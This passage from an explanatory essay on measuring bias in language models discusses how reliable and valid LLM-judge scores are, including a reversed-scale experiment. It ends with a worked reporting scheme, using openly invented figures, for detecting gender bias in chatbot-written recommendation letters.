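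This doesn't make the models better referees, because they learn from similar text and may share the same mistakes. Close agreement is not universal either. Across all 13 measures in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study of company transcripts, the average rank correlation between two of the seven models was only 0.52. On average, the scores varied for three reasons of nearly equal size:

- 34% of the variation came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on.
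- 33% came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others.
- 32% came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts.

The second kind of variation has little effect on the gap between groups, since a judge model that adds half a point to every score raises both groups' scores equally. But it makes scores hard to compare across studies that use different judges. The third kind is more dangerous because a judge could score texts about one group differently.

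Agreement between the models also depended on what they were scoring. The share of variation they agreed on was 74% for sentiment and 13% for integrity. Bias is probably more like integrity, since both require a judgement about what counts as bias or integrity. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave reliable rankings for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five.

A single model used as a judge can be extremely consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used a Qwen model to score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation for how much concern they showed about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.99. But the scores correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the submitting organisations' answers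 to survey questions on those subjects.

The model may have scored the submissions correctly, since organisations have reasons to express more or less concern in public than in a survey. Business associations, for instance, seemed more worried in their submissions than in the survey. But the scores would have badly misled anyone who used them to estimate the survey answers, and repeating the measurement would not have revealed the problem.

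Judges' scores can even depend on which end of the scale is good. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score texts on a normal scale and on a reversed one, where "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the reversed scores back, on a five-point scale by subtracting them from 6. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted scores would match its scores on the normal scale.

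They also repeated the normal scoring to allow for ordinary noise. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 80.8% of the time when it was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the rate dropped from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded two percentage points in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs. These benchmarks concern qualities such as accuracy and coherence, so the effect on bias ratings could be larger or smaller.

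Bias studies use scales that run in opposite directions. Berrayana and colleagues' judge gave 10 to an unbiased answer. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) used a score of 1 for the least bias. As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest scoring everything in both directions and averaging the results. If a judge gives a 4 on the normal scale and a 3 on the reversed one, which converts to a 3 on the normal scale, the average is 3.5.

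A simple count can provide another check on a judge. Ullasci and colleagues gave models 15 pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and had them choose adjectives to describe the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest gap between dialects in the judge's scores, and its adjective counts also differed in the same direction. It called the writer "lazy" 3 times and "intelligent" 14 times for standard English, compared with 10 and 7 times for African American English. The sample is small, but a reader can see the difference without relying on the judge.

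### Reasons to use imperfect scores

An imperfect score is best justified for tracking one system over time, because errors that stay the same partly cancel. Suppose 5% of an old version's responses and 2.5% of the new version's are hostile, and a word list catches 40% of the hostile responses from each. The measured rates are 2% and 1%. Both are far too low, but they correctly show that hostility has halved.

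The comparison fails if the list's error rates differ between versions of the system. If the new version is just as hostile but uses fewer slurs, the list might catch only 20% of its hostile responses. The measured rate would again fall from 2% to 1%, with no real improvement. Someone therefore needs to read a new sample of responses after each major change to the model.

Scores are also useful because a large, repeatable gap is a good reason to read the responses behind it, even if the score can't establish that they are harmful. Without scores, people often rely on a few striking examples, which are even less representative.

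A score that is unsuitable for one purpose may still be suitable for another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, but consider it a good tool for describing bias in human writing. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) adds that a measure that is reliable but not valid may work for another kind of bias, and that an unreliable measure may need only a new method if the definition behind it is sound.

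### A worked reporting scheme

Suppose a university wants to know whether a chatbot writes weaker recommendation letters for women. The plan below shows what a useful report could contain, using invented figures.

| Part | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Letters credit women with less of their own work than men with the same record, which could reduce their chances of a job |
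| Prompts | 40 student biographies with ten achievements each, in a male and a female version, with five wordings of the request: 400 letters |
| Baseline | A second set of 200 letters about the men, from the same prompts |
| Settings | Exact model version, date, system instructions, temperature and length limit |
| Lexical measure | Agentic words per 100 words, with the full list |
| Semantic measure | Share of the ten achievements that the letter credits to the student, as checked by a named language model |
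| Human-read sample | 60 letters about men and 60 about women, with names and pronouns hidden |

The two measures are deliberately different, so they are less likely to make the same mistake than two word lists would be. A word list can miss an achievement described in unusual wording, while a language model may misread a sentence.

The report then gives each gap with a 95% interval. Letters based on the same biography resemble each other, so the researchers treat the 40 biographies, not the 400 letters, as independent. They average each biography's gap over the five wordings. If the 40 gaps in credited achievements have a mean of 7 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 15/√40 = 2.4, and the interval is about 7 ± 4.8.

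| Measure | Men | Women | Gap (95% interval) | Gap between two sets about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic words per 100 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 0.30 (0.04 to 0.56) | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.31) |
| Achievements credited | 62% | 55% | 7 points (2.2 to 11.8) | 1 point (−3.8 to 5.8) |

Both measures favour men, and neither shows a clear gap between the two sets about men. The lexical result is barely distinguishable from zero, so it is not strong evidence on its own.

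At least two people read each letter in the human sample without seeing its scores. They mark which achievements the letter credits to the student and rate how much of a leader the student seems. The report shows how well the readers agree, some information about their backgrounds, and the correlation between their leadership ratings and the word counts. It also compares the readers' marks with the language model's, separately for men and women.

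Suppose the model has no false positives but finds only 90% of the credits that people find in men's letters and 88% of those in women's. The corrected rates are 62/0.90 = 69% for men's letters and 55/0.88 = 62.5% for women's, so most of the gap remains. If the model found only 80% of the credits in women's letters, their corrected rate would be 55/0.80 = 69%, and the gap would disappear.
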